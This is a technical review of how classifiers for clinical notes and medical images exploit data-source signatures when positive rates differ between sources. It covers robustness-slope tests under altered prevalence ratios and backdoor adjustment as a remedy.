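Howell, Barnes and colleagues (2020) raised the problem for clinical text in *Controlling for Confounding Variables*, which deals with goals-of-care conversations. The identifying features there would be those of a type of note or a clinical service rather than a hospital. A palliative care consultation, for example, is likely to have its own headings and to record such a conversation. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the type of note, without finding any discussion of the patient's wishes.

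The dementia case directly tests whether a model can identify the source. Guo, Li and colleagues (*Crossing the “Cookie Theft” Corpus Chasm*, 2021) wanted to detect Alzheimer's dementia from people's descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing used as a standard language test. The public collection for this task, ADReSS, had only 108 training transcripts, half of them from people with dementia. The team added descriptions of the same picture from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed people who finished high school in 1957, along with some of their siblings and spouses.

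The Wisconsin data had no dementia diagnoses, so Guo and colleagues inferred the labels. The 839 participants they labeled healthy controls had named enough animals or foods in a minute and reported no diagnosis of mental illness. The 115 they labeled cases had failed one of these criteria. In one version of the training data, the team added only the controls, so the positive rate was 50% in ADReSS and zero in the Wisconsin set.

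With rates like these, a model can seem to perform very well on the pooled data without learning anything about dementia. Suppose it gave every ADReSS transcript the same high score and every Wisconsin transcript the same low one. The area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative, would be 0.97. Within ADReSS, it would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

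The Wisconsin and ADReSS transcripts looked alike to Guo and colleagues. The speakers were all describing the same picture, and the team had removed the ums, ahs, unintelligible passages and examiner's words from the Wisconsin transcripts and dropped the unusually long and short ones. If the ADReSS transcripts had not gone through the same steps, the cleaning itself could have introduced differences between the two sets. The team then trained a BERT model to predict the diagnosis and the source together. In nine of ten runs, the model identified the source of every test transcript, and in the other run it identified the source of about 98% of them.

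All those test transcripts came from ADReSS, so a model that always answered "ADReSS" would also have had a perfect score. But Guo and colleagues also ran the model once on held-out transcripts from both sources, and it made no mistakes, which is good evidence that it could identify the source. They could not say which cues it used, so it is doubtful that a team can find every signature by reading a sample of notes.

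The experiment doesn't settle whether the model used the source to predict dementia. Adding the Wisconsin controls to the training data and giving more weight to the rarer dementia cases raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.883 to 0.923 on the 54 ADReSS test transcripts. These transcripts all share one source, so the source could not help the model rank them, and the model must have learned something else from the extra data. The test also could not show any harm from using the source. A model that did so would be more likely to miss dementia in a Wisconsin participant, because it had seen only healthy people from that study.

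Guo and colleagues also thought that making the model predict the source alongside the diagnosis might reduce the confounding, because this mostly improved scores on a mixture of both sources. But that test had the same rates as the training data, so using the source would also have raised a model's score. They acknowledge that a proper check would need validation data with deliberately altered rates.

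### Filler words, greetings and template phrases

Word-importance analyses test more directly whether a model relied on signs of a text's source. Ding fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect distorted thinking in the text messages and transcribed audio diaries of the cognitive-distortion set, without any step to reduce confounding. Ding then averaged the SHAP values of each token (a word or part of one) over 500 validation texts from each source.

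In the diaries, the two most influential tokens were "Okay" and "Yeah", followed closely by "Uh" and "Um". In the text messages, "Hi", "Phone" and "Thank" were three of the top four. All of these tokens had negative values, so they lowered the predicted chance of distortion. Only five tokens were among the 30 most influential in both sources. The table gives their values in the unadjusted model and in a version from which Ding had subtracted knowledge of the source. A dash means the token was no longer among the top 30.

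| Token | Diaries, unadjusted | Messages, unadjusted | Diaries, adjusted | Messages, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | −0.41 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Yeah | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Hi | −0.26 | −0.37 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Yes | −0.20 | −0.22 | – | −0.08 |
| distressed | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.13 | – |

Ding concludes that the unadjusted model used different features in the two sources. For example, "okay" ranked first in the diaries and twentieth in the messages. It is less clear that the model used the filler words and greetings as proxies for the source. If it did, words typical of the source with the higher positive rate should have raised the prediction, and words typical of the other source should have lowered it. But the diaries' fillers and the messages' greetings both lowered it.

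A simpler explanation is that "okay, yeah" and "hi, thanks" tend to occur in short, routine remarks that contain no distorted thinking. If so, they would be fair evidence of its absence in either source. Some of the words also identify the source poorly, since "hi" was also influential in the diaries and "uh" in the messages.

Other tokens in the list look more suspicious. In the diaries, "audible" and an opening angle bracket lowered the prediction, and both may come from transcribers' marks for speech they could not make out. "Hallucinations" raised the prediction, probably in part because it helps to identify a diary, since the people who kept the diaries hear voices. But the word could also reflect how the person was thinking, so it is hard to say how much of its influence is confounding.

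The comparison with the adjusted model is also ambiguous. The influence of "Okay" and "Yeah" in the diaries fell by about 60%, and the shared tokens ranked more similarly in the two sources, which Ding takes as a sign that the adjusted model uses common features more evenly. But the influence of "distressed" in the diaries also fell by 43%, and that of "stupid" by 59%. The adjustment seems to have reduced the influence of individual words in general, including ones obviously connected to distorted thinking.

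The cleft-surgery study has clearer examples of template language. Cox and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the procedures described in each note, such as cleft lip repair, cleft palate repair or a bone graft. They used the 630 notes that their software could read, from 311 patients aged up to 19. They represented each note by its words and two-word phrases, giving a term more weight if it was frequent in that note and rare in the others, and kept the 500 most useful terms. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its average AUPRC was 0.84.

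The phrases with the most weight included "wish proceed" and "take operative". The software had removed words like "to" and "the" and reduced the rest to their base forms, so the originals were presumably something like "wishes to proceed" and "taken to the operative suite". Neither has any obvious connection with the type of operation. Cox and colleagues write that the most important terms match a clinical understanding of the procedures, but they single out these phrases as a sign that the model may partly be using the habits of the hospital or of individual surgeons.

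This could happen if the cleft surgeons share a template that other departments don't have. The notes also described 581 other procedures, including ear tubes, spinal fusions and heart repairs, so a phrase from the cleft team's template would help separate its operations from the rest. Cox and colleagues did not test this by comparing surgeons or by running the model at another hospital. Their analysis is evidence that the classifier used these phrases, and it is a reasonable guess that the phrases worked as signatures. For some rare procedures, the researchers also added training notes written by GPT-4o, and machine-written text can have its own signature.

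### Stronger evidence from medical images

Computer-vision researchers studied source identification earlier. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether a classifier could identify which of 12 public image collections a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied whether neural networks can identify the hospital an X-ray came from and whether they use it to predict pneumonia. One network identified whether an X-ray came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or Mount Sinai in New York with more than 99.9% accuracy. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in the NIH images, so ranking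 patients by hospital alone gave an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

A drop like that has many possible causes, since a third hospital's images can differ in many ways. The team's other experiment is better evidence that the model used the source. They resampled the training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The resulting model scored higher on a test set with the same imbalance than a model trained and tested with equal rates, but it did not score higher on the Indiana images. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

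Microscope slides of tissue are similar, because laboratories differ in how they stain and scan them. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) used 8,579 slides from 141 sites in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection. They trained a small classifier to identify a slide's site from the features extracted by each of two networks with the same design. Among the 24 largest contributors, the classifier was 70% accurate with features from a network trained only on pictures of everyday objects, and 86% accurate with features from a network trained to classify cancer types on Atlas slides.

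Dehkharghanian and colleagues infer that the second network had exploited the site to classify cancers. To check that it wasn't simply recognising sites by the cancers they sent, they repeated the test within each cancer type, and its features were still 14% more accurate on average than the first network's. But the second network had also seen many pathology slides, while the first had seen none. That familiarity alone might have made it better at telling stains and scanners apart. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network's features can identify the site, but only suggestive evidence that it used the site to classify cancers.

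Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested the two separately in nine foundation models, which are large networks trained on unlabelled slides from many places so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. Simple classifiers trained on the models' features could nearly always tell two Dutch hospitals apart. Among five sites in the United States and elsewhere, most classifiers identified the source with over 90% accuracy. Newer models generally revealed the source more clearly than older ones.

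To test whether classifiers relied on a patch's source hospital, Kömen and colleagues trained them to recognise cancer in small patches of tissue from the Dutch hospitals. Each training set had 15,000 patches from each hospital, and half of all the patches were cancerous. Only the split of cancerous patches between the hospitals changed. Cancerous patches made up 50% of each hospital's patches in the first set, 67% of one hospital's and 33% of the other's in the second, 83% and 17% in the third, and 100% and 0% in the fourth. They tested every classifier on the same set, in which all the cancerous patches came from the hospital with less cancer in the unequal training sets and all the normal patches came from the other.

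Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training. In the most extreme case it fell to roughly 20% to 50%, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. The changed link between hospital and cancer is by far the best explanation, since the amount of data from each hospital and the overall cancer rate stayed the same. The extreme case is a slightly unfair test, because hospital and cancer coincided perfectly in training and nothing in the labels favoured one over the other. But accuracy had already dropped markedly when the hospitals' cancer rates were 83% and 17%, so that one patch in six went against its hospital's pattern.

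Standardising the slides' colours helped only somewhat. Classifiers could still identify the Dutch hospital with more than 97% accuracy for most models, and cancer detection in the extreme case stayed below chance.

The same experiment has the clearest evidence that a model can contain more information about the source without its predictions depending on it more. Newer models such as Virchow and UNI contained more information about the source than most older ones, yet their cancer predictions held up slightly better in the two intermediate cases. They may also have represented the cancer more clearly, which would make the classifier less likely to rely on the hospital. A high score from a source classifier is therefore a poor measure of how much damage to expect. Image experiments can't show whether larger language models behave the same way with clinical notes.

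A model can also go wrong because of the source when there is no difference in rates to exploit. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, evaluated ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. The centre was predictable with up to 99.3% accuracy. They then looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, meaning the patches that a model represented most similarly. They divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre:

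robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Nine models scored below 1, so the centre influenced which patches ended up close together more than the cancer did. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

de Jong and colleagues also classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the errors. For breast and colon cancer, every centre had supplied the same number of slides, so the centre said nothing about which of the two a patient had. If the models had ignored the centre, about a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For one model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The source clearly contributed to these mistakes, but they are not confounding by provenance, because the classifier had no difference in rates to learn. Balancing the rates across sources would not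 have prevented them.

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, propose a way to measure use directly. They train a model without any data from one centre and record its error rate on that centre's slides, separately for each cancer type. Then they train it again with the centre's slides included, except for those of one cancer type. If the model gets worse at the missing type, even though it has now seen more slides from that centre, it is probably treating the centre's appearance as a sign of the other types. Their measure is the rise in error for the missing type minus the average rise for the included types:

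deceptive signal = Δ(missing type) − average Δ(included types)

Suppose errors on the missing type rise from 20% to 50%, while errors on the included types fall from 20% to 10%. The signal is 0.30 − (−0.10), or 0.40, on a scale from −2 to 2, where values near zero mean little reliance on the centre. Kheiri and colleagues report that cancer models trained on the Atlas relied substantially on centre artefacts.

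The procedure needs only source labels and control over the training data, so a team could apply it to notes. The team would train a classifier without hospital B's notes, train it again with B's negative notes added, and check whether it misses more of B's positive notes. With a yes-or-no outcome, adding negative notes also lowers the overall positive rate, which can make a model miss more positives even if it never learns to recognise B. The team could correct for this by adding the same number of extra negative notes from hospital A in the comparison run.

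The dementia researchers had already done half of this experiment by adding only healthy people from Wisconsin. The other half would have required transcripts from people in Wisconsin known to have dementia, but the study had not yet collected those diagnoses.

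## Measuring how a model holds up when source rates change

A random test set cannot reveal the harm done when source rates change, so Ding and colleagues build test sets with deliberately altered rates. They adapted this method from work by Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta on confounding in text classification. They score the same model on different selections of the notes they already have.

### Drawing the test sets

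The researchers start with a pool of notes whose labels and sources they know. They choose a positive rate for each source, draw a training set with those rates, and train the model. From the remaining notes they draw a series of test sets, each with a different prevalence ratio:

α = positive rate in the second source / positive rate in the first source

In the original version, every test set has the same overall positive rate as the training data and the same share of notes from each source. Once the researchers have picked a ratio, these two conditions fix the rate in each source. If r is the overall positive rate and c is the second source's share of the notes, then

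rate in the first source = r / (1 − c + c × α)

and the rate in the second source is α times that.

The two hospitals from the earlier example contribute equal numbers of notes and have positive rates of 50% (A) and 10% (B). The training ratio is 0.2 and the overall rate is 30%. For a test ratio of 2, the formula gives a positive rate of 0.3 / (0.5 + 1) = 20% at A and 40% at B. The table shows how the two models from that example would score, one using both the clinical phrase and the source, and the other using only the phrase.

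| Test ratio | Positive at A | Positive at B | AUPRC, using the source | AUPRC, blind to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The last step is to fit a straight line through the scores:

AUPRC = intercept + β × log₁₀(α_test)

The robustness slope, β, is the change in AUPRC for each tenfold increase in the test ratio. It is about −0.25 for the model that uses the source and zero for the one that doesn't. The slope is calculated on the logarithm of the ratio, so ratios of 5 and 1/5, which describe the same gap in opposite directions, are equally far from 1.

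Ding also reports the AUPRC at two test ratios. In the best case, the test ratio equals the training ratio, and in the worst case, it is the reciprocal of the training ratio. The model that uses the source scores 0.61 in the best case and 0.27 in the worst. The worst case is a convention rather than a true minimum, since a test ratio of 10 would lower the score further.

In their first experiment on SHAC, Ding and colleagues trained on 2,000 sections and tested on 500, repeating every draw five times. They tried 17 mixes of the two sources and 201 test ratios from 0 to 10, for 3,417 combinations, but SHAC had enough notes for only 1,287. The ratios were evenly spaced, so 180 of the 201 were above 1 and few tests covered shifts in the other direction. The group later switched to ratios that double at each step, such as 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4.

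### What to hold constant

Keeping the overall rate and the mix of sources fixed is meant to isolate the effect of the source rates. A change in the overall rate would change AUPRC even if the model ignored the source. If one hospital's notes are harder to classify than another's, a test set with more of them would also lower the score.

However, the conditions also rule out many shifts. Ding's thesis drops them and gives an example that breaks both:

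| | Positive at A | Positive at B | Ratio, B to A | Overall positive rate | A's share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 of 200 (10%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 5 | 40% | 25% |
| Test | 60 of 120 (50%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.2 | 34% | 60% |

The two hospitals have swapped rates. Under the original conditions, A would have to supply 25% of the test notes and the overall rate would have to stay at 40%. For a ratio of 0.2, the formula then gives a positive rate of 0.4 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 100%, at A and 20% at B. No lower ratio would be possible, because A's rate can't exceed 100%. Without the conditions, researchers can test larger shifts and also vary the hospitals' shares of the notes, which might change in practice.

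The drawback is that the slope no longer measures only the effect of the source rates. On this test, the AUPRC of the source-blind model from the earlier example would fall from 0.56 at an overall rate of 40% to 0.50 at 34%. The resulting slope of 0.04 is about as steep as those of some real models on SHAC, even though the source-blind model cannot distinguish between the hospitals.

Ding avoided most of this problem when comparing RoBERTa and Llama-2 by giving every reported test set an overall positive rate of 50% and equal numbers of notes from each source. This makes the scores comparable across test ratios. But the training sets had an overall rate of 30%, so even a test set with the same ratio as the training set did not reproduce the training conditions. For example, training rates of 50% and 10% give a ratio of 0.2, but a test set with that ratio and an overall rate of 50% needs rates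 of 83% and 17%.

The best case is itself a provenance shift because the rate within each source has changed, although Ding describes it as having no shift. The source is also more informative in the test than in training, since coming from the first source multiplies the odds of a positive label by 25 rather than 9. The best-case scores may therefore overstate how well a model that uses the source performs. In 2026, Tan and colleagues went back to matching the overall rate and the source mix, setting both to 50% in training and testing.

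### The sign of the slope and overcorrection

The expected sign of the slope depends on the training ratio. If that ratio is below 1, positives were more common in the first source during training. A model that learned this difference will do worse as the test ratio rises, so its slope will be negative. If the training ratio is above 1, a model that learned the difference will have a positive slope.

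A slope with the opposite sign indicates overcorrection. Suppose a developer tries to remove the source's influence from the two-hospital model and goes too far, so that the model ranks all of B's notes above all of A's. Its AUPRC would be 0.27 at the training ratio of 0.2 and 0.61 at the reversed ratio of 5. The model still depends on the source, but it now performs better when the hospitals' rates are reversed than when they match the training data.

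Ding measures robustness by the absolute value of the slope β, which hides the direction of the model's reliance on the source. One remedy changed Llama-2's slope on the cognitive-distortion data from −0.198 to +0.152. Ding counts this as an improvement because 0.152 is closer to zero, but the model still relied on the source almost as much, in the opposite direction. Studies should report the sign and size of β, along with the best and worst cases.

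### How unadjusted models fare

Ding's 2024 thesis has the widest comparison of unadjusted models. The training sets had 800 texts, half from each source. The sources' positive rates were 50% and 10% in one version (a ratio of 0.2) and swapped in the other (a ratio of 5). The models were logistic regression, using either word-presence vectors or Sentence-BERT embeddings, and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. The table gives their robustness slopes.

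| Model | Cognitive distortion, 0.2 | Cognitive distortion, 5 | Hate speech, 0.2 | Hate speech, 5 | SHAC, 0.2 | SHAC, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-presence vectors | −0.158 | 0.113 | −0.154 | 0.150 | −0.047 | 0.048 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.216 | 0.079 | −0.139 | 0.067 | −0.083 | 0.064 |
| RoBERTa | −0.226 | 0.216 | −0.232 | 0.260 | −0.044 | 0.029 |
| Llama-2 | −0.198 | 0.214 | −0.095 | 0.171 | −0.017 | 0.021 |

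Every slope has the sign expected of a model that uses the source. The best and worst cases are 1.4 units apart on the logarithmic scale, so RoBERTa's slope of −0.226 corresponds to a fall of about 0.32 in AUPRC. RoBERTa had the steepest slopes on average (0.168, ignoring the sign), while the other three models averaged between 0.108 and 0.119. Llama-2 is about 56 times as large as RoBERTa but had shallower slopes on average, so sensitivity did not rise steadily with model size.

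Small differences in the table may not mean much. RoBERTa's slope on the cognitive-distortion data at a training ratio of 5 is 0.216 in the table but was 0.156 in a separate set of experiments. The direction of the training gap can also matter a great deal. Sentence-BERT's slope on the same data was almost three times as steep in one direction as in the other, perhaps because one source is harder to classify. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing both directions.

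Some worst-case scores were close to that of a random ranking, which would be about 0.5 because half of the test texts were positive. On the cognitive-distortion data, RoBERTa scored 0.58 and 0.62 at the two training ratios, and Llama-2 scored 0.57 and 0.54. On hate speech, RoBERTa's score fell to 0.49 when the training ratio was 5. On SHAC, Llama-2 still scored 0.96 and 0.95, and even word-presence vectors scored 0.89 and 0.88. Social histories often state drug use outright, which is probably why the source made little difference.

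SHAC is the only one of the three datasets made up of clinical notes, so the evidence for severe damage comes from other kinds of text. A clinical outcome that notes express less directly could give results closer to those for cognitive distortion, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

### Whether pretraining helps

In 2023, Ding and colleagues tested whether pretraining on general text makes language models less dependent on hospital-specific wording. They trained a logistic regression on embeddings from Sentence-BERT and Llama 2, without fine-tuning either model. For Llama 2, they averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in each text.

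The table gives the slopes on SHAC at a training ratio of 0.33, for three overall positive rates.

| Representation | 20% positive | 48% positive | 72% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-presence vectors | −0.016 | −0.024 | −0.016 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 | −0.044 | −0.028 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.012 | −0.024 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.012 | −0.022 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.018 | −0.027 | −0.012 |

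Sentence-BERT was roughly twice as sensitive to the shift as word-presence vectors, which matches the group's first experiment on SHAC. Llama 2 was about as sensitive as word-presence vectors, and its largest version did no better overall than its smallest. Ding and colleagues write that the pretrained representations have "no innate advantage in robustness" over word-presence vectors, but their conclusion credits the pretrained representations with some robustness. The quoted statement fits the SHAC numbers better. On hate speech, the pretrained models had slightly flatter slopes, by 0.006 at most, and clearly higher AUPRC.

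On SHAC, the fine-tuned Llama-2 in the 2024 thesis had flatter slopes (0.017 and 0.021) than word-presence vectors (0.047 and 0.048). Fine-tuning lets a model adapt its representation to the task, which may have made the evidence of drug use easier to pick out. But on the cognitive-distortion data, the same model was more sensitive to changes in source rates than word-presence vectors were, so fine-tuning does not reliably protect against them.

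Slopes from the two studies are not directly comparable. With word-presence vectors, the hate-speech slopes were between −0.024 and −0.044 in the 2023 study but had a magnitude of about 0.15 in the 2024 study. The later study had a wider gap between the sources' training rates, and its training sets had 800 texts instead of 4,000. Either difference could have made the models rely more on the source. A slope is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sources' training rates and the amount of training data.

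Recent tests have still used older models. In 2026, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 model, on data where positives were about four times as common in one source as in the other. They then reversed the rates and measured accuracy on the group of texts the model handled worst. This accuracy was 0.83 on SHAC, 0.51 on hate speech, and 0.37 on predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours. In the last task, the two sources were patients admitted through the emergency room and patients admitted by other routes. All were from MIMIC-III, so a serious problem can arise within a single hospital's notes.

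Tan and colleagues also found that a model's score under the training rates poorly predicted its score after the reversal. Across five runs, similar scores before the reversal went with quite different scores after it. The prevalence ratio, α, was a much better predictor. A straight line against log α accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy, depending on the dataset, which supports using a line to summarise the results.

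The newest model in these experiments is Llama 2, released in 2023. Current models are far more capable and may be better at finding the clinical evidence or at recognising the source, so a team that fine-tunes one on pooled notes would need to run the test itself.

### More than two sources or labels

When there are more than two sources or labels, Tan and colleagues define a ratio for each label in each source, dividing the label's rate there by its rate in all the other sources combined. In Ding's hypothetical cancer table, 80% of hospital A's notes are labeled malignant, compared with 40% at the other three hospitals together, so the ratio for malignancy at A is 2. These ratios show whether each label is more or less common at a hospital than elsewhere, but the table's four hospitals and three labels require 12 of them, and a ratio has no usable logarithm when a rate is zero.

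Ding's alternative is a divergence, which gives a single number. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a training distribution P and a test distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over the labels. Ding offers the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a symmetric version, but the formula printed in the thesis is the average of KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), which is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M:

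JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The difference between the printed formula and the correct one matters when a label is missing from one of the distributions. At hospital C in Ding's table, 70% of the notes show no cancer, 30% show a benign tumour and none show a malignant one. If the test rates are 60%, 30% and 10%, the printed formula gives infinity because it divides the 10% malignant rate by zero. The correct formula gives 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, using base-2 logarithms.

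This divergence compares one hospital with itself, so a team with several hospitals would have to combine the results, for example by averaging them in proportion to each hospital's share of the notes. Even the combined figure measures only the size of a shift. It can be the same whether the gap between two hospitals' rates widens or narrows, though a model that uses the source may do better when the gap widens and worse when it narrows. The divergence also has no equivalent of the reciprocal ratio to define a worst case, and no positive or negative sign to reveal overcorrection. Few tests have covered more than two sources, so nobody knows how well either approach predicts a model's performance.

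### Weaknesses of the test

The shifts are synthetic. Drawing more of a hospital's positive notes changes how many are in the test set but not how clinicians wrote them, and Ding acknowledges that the framework assumes the text within each source stays the same. In a real hospital, whatever changes the rate may also change the notes. For example, if a palliative care service starts screening every patient, its notes may become shorter and more standardised as its positive rate falls. Performance could therefore change more or less than it does in the test.

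The test also doesn't measure how likely a shift is. Going from a ratio of 5 to 0.2 is a 25-fold change. Ding defends testing extreme shifts by pointing to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the influence of ethnicity, sex and other illnesses on hospital deaths in England changed within months. This example shows that relationships in health data can change quickly, but not that two hospitals are likely to swap rates. The worst case is best treated as a stress test, and a hospital network could learn more by testing the range of ratios in its own records.

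The ratio of two hospitals' rates doesn't show how high the rates are. Rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2, and so do rates of 90% and 45%. But the odds of a positive label at the hospital with the higher rate are about twice those at the other hospital in the first pair, and 11 times in the second. The ratio of rates also depends on which label counts as positive. If "positive" meant the absence of the condition, the second pair would become 10% and 55%, with a ratio of 5.5 instead of 2. The ratio of the odds would be the same size either way, which makes it a better measure of how much a model could gain from using the source.

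Ding points out that a flat slope can also go with poor accuracy. A model that ranked notes at random would have a slope of zero. Even among useful models, the flatter one is not always better. When Ding trained on the cognitive-distortion data at a ratio of 0.2, word-presence vectors had a flatter slope than Sentence-BERT, but both had a worst-case AUPRC of 0.59, and Sentence-BERT probably did better when the rates matched.

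The slope can vary with the overall positive rate chosen for the test sets, even when that rate is the same in all of them. Sentence-BERT's slope on SHAC was −0.044 when 48% of the notes were positive and −0.028 when 72% were. At the higher rate, even a random ranking scores about 0.72, so there is less room for the score to fall.

Scoring the hospitals' notes together can also exaggerate the harm to any one hospital. In the worked example, the whole slope of −0.25 comes from ranking one hospital's notes against the other's, which matters only if a network ranks patients from both hospitals in a single list. Ding plots AUPRC separately for each source, and a team should do the same if its hospitals will use the model independently.

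Finally, AUPRC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Halving every probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the slope, unchanged. The source-blind model in the example has a slope of zero, but when the hospitals' rates differ, its probabilities are too low at one and too high at the other. Tan and colleagues' toolkit for automating these tests can also compute expected calibration error, which summarises the gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates. A hospital that flags every note above a fixed probability needs to check calibration separately for each source.

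## Backdoor adjustment, which averages predictions over the possible sources

The first remedy Ding and colleagues tested this way was backdoor adjustment. During training, the developer tells the classifier which source each note came from. For a new note, the classifier makes one prediction for each possible source, and the developer averages the predictions.

### Pearl's formula

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method to estimate causes and effects without an experiment. Suppose researchers want to know how exercise, x, affects health, y, and the only confounder is age, z. Then

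P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over the age groups, and do(x) means that someone sets x, for example by assigning people to exercise, instead of just observing it. The researchers estimate the health of exercisers within each age group, then average the estimates using each group's share of the whole population. A simple comparison would in effect use each group's share of the exercisers, P(z | x), which gives too much weight to the young.

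The "back door" is the path from exercise back to age and then to health. The formula is valid if z blocks every path between x and y that has an arrow pointing into x, and if x does not influence z.

In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta adapt the formula to text, with x as the words, y as the label and z as the confounder. They assume that the developer knows z for the training texts but not for new ones. They use the formula only for prediction and make no causal claim.

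In the two-hospital example, a patient whose note contains a clinical phrase has a 75% chance of the outcome at A and a 25% chance at B, and each hospital supplied half the notes. The adjusted estimate is ½ × 75% + ½ × 25%, so every note with the phrase gets 50%, whichever hospital it came from. Notes without the phrase get 19%. These estimates stay the same when the hospitals' rates reverse.

The source-blind model gave 56% and 18%. These differ from the adjusted model's figures because 160 of the 256 notes with the phrase came from A, so the source-blind model in effect gives A a weight of 62.5% instead of 50%. Both models rank the notes in the same order, and both have a robustness slope of zero. But 56% of the notes with the phrase are positive, before and after the reversal, so the adjusted probability is slightly too low even for the pooled notes. A hospital that flags notes above a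 fixed cut-off would need to recalibrate the adjusted probabilities.

### The algorithm

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add one variable per source to each training note's features. Set the variable for the note's own source to a number v, usually 1 or 10, and set the others to 0.
2. Fit a logistic regression that includes these variables.
3. Calculate P(z), each source's share of the training notes.
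4. For a new note, predict the outcome once per source, as if the note had come from there, and average the predictions using the weights P(z).

(The equation for P(z) in Ding and colleagues' first paper counts labels instead of sources, evidently a misprint.)

The fitted model is

P(Y = 1 | x, z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β·x + v × γ_z))

where β·x is the total contribution of the text and γ_z is the weight for source z. The text weights β are the same for every source. If one note has a higher β·x than another, it gets a higher prediction for each source and therefore a higher average. The averaging in step 4 changes the probabilities but never the order of the notes, so it has no effect on AUPRC. Any improvement in AUPRC must come from step 2, where the source variables change what the model learns about the words.

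### Why the source variable takes weight away from source signatures

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, explain this with omitted-variable bias, a standard idea in statistics. Suppose a label depends on a word x and a source z:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z

If the developer leaves out the source variable z, the word's weight becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁, where δ₁ is how much the word's presence changes the expected value of z. The bias, β₂δ₁, is the strength of the source's link to the label (β₂) times the strength of its link to the word (δ₁).

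The header that appeared on 90% of A's notes and 10% of B's has no clinical meaning, so β₁ is zero. The hospitals' rates differ by 0.4, and the header raises the chance that a note came from A by 0.8, from 10% to 90%. Its weight is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is the difference between the 46% and 14% estimates calculated earlier for notes with and without it. Once the model includes the source, that variable accounts for the difference in rates and the header's weight falls to zero.

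In practice the weight does not fall all the way. Text classifiers have thousands of features, so developers usually add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Training then maximises

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, zᵢ) − λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty squares each weight, so it is smaller for several small weights than for one large weight with the same total. If 20 words identify the hospital as accurately as the source variables do, the model will spread the difference in rates across both the words and the source variables.

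The scaling value v changes this balance. With v = 10, a source weight can be a tenth as large and have the same effect, so it costs a hundredth as much. Suppose k words each identify one of two hospitals perfectly, and the model still reproduces the whole difference in log-odds between them. The cheapest solution leaves the words with this share of the difference:

k / (k + 2v²)

For 20 words, the share is 91% when v = 1, 9% when v = 10 and 0.1% when v = 100. Real signatures are less reliable, but the calculation shows why two extra variables can matter among thousands, and why the default of v = 1 may have little effect.

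### Landeiro and Culotta's experiments

In their main test, Landeiro and Culotta used the words in 6,000 Twitter users' tweets to predict whether each user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the share of men who lived in New York from 10% to 90%, separately in the training and test data. When the correlation between gender and city differed by 0.6 or more between the two datasets, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than no adjustment and about 15 points more accurate than adjustment with v = 1. When the correlation was the same in both, adjustment with v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

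Adjustment changed the weights as the theory predicts. In models trained on data where 90% of the New Yorkers were men, the weights of words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers" shrank slightly, while those of "makeup", "bestie" and other words associated with gender shrank almost to zero. Adjustment also corrected the weights of words that were associated with one city in the pooled data but with the other among men and women separately.

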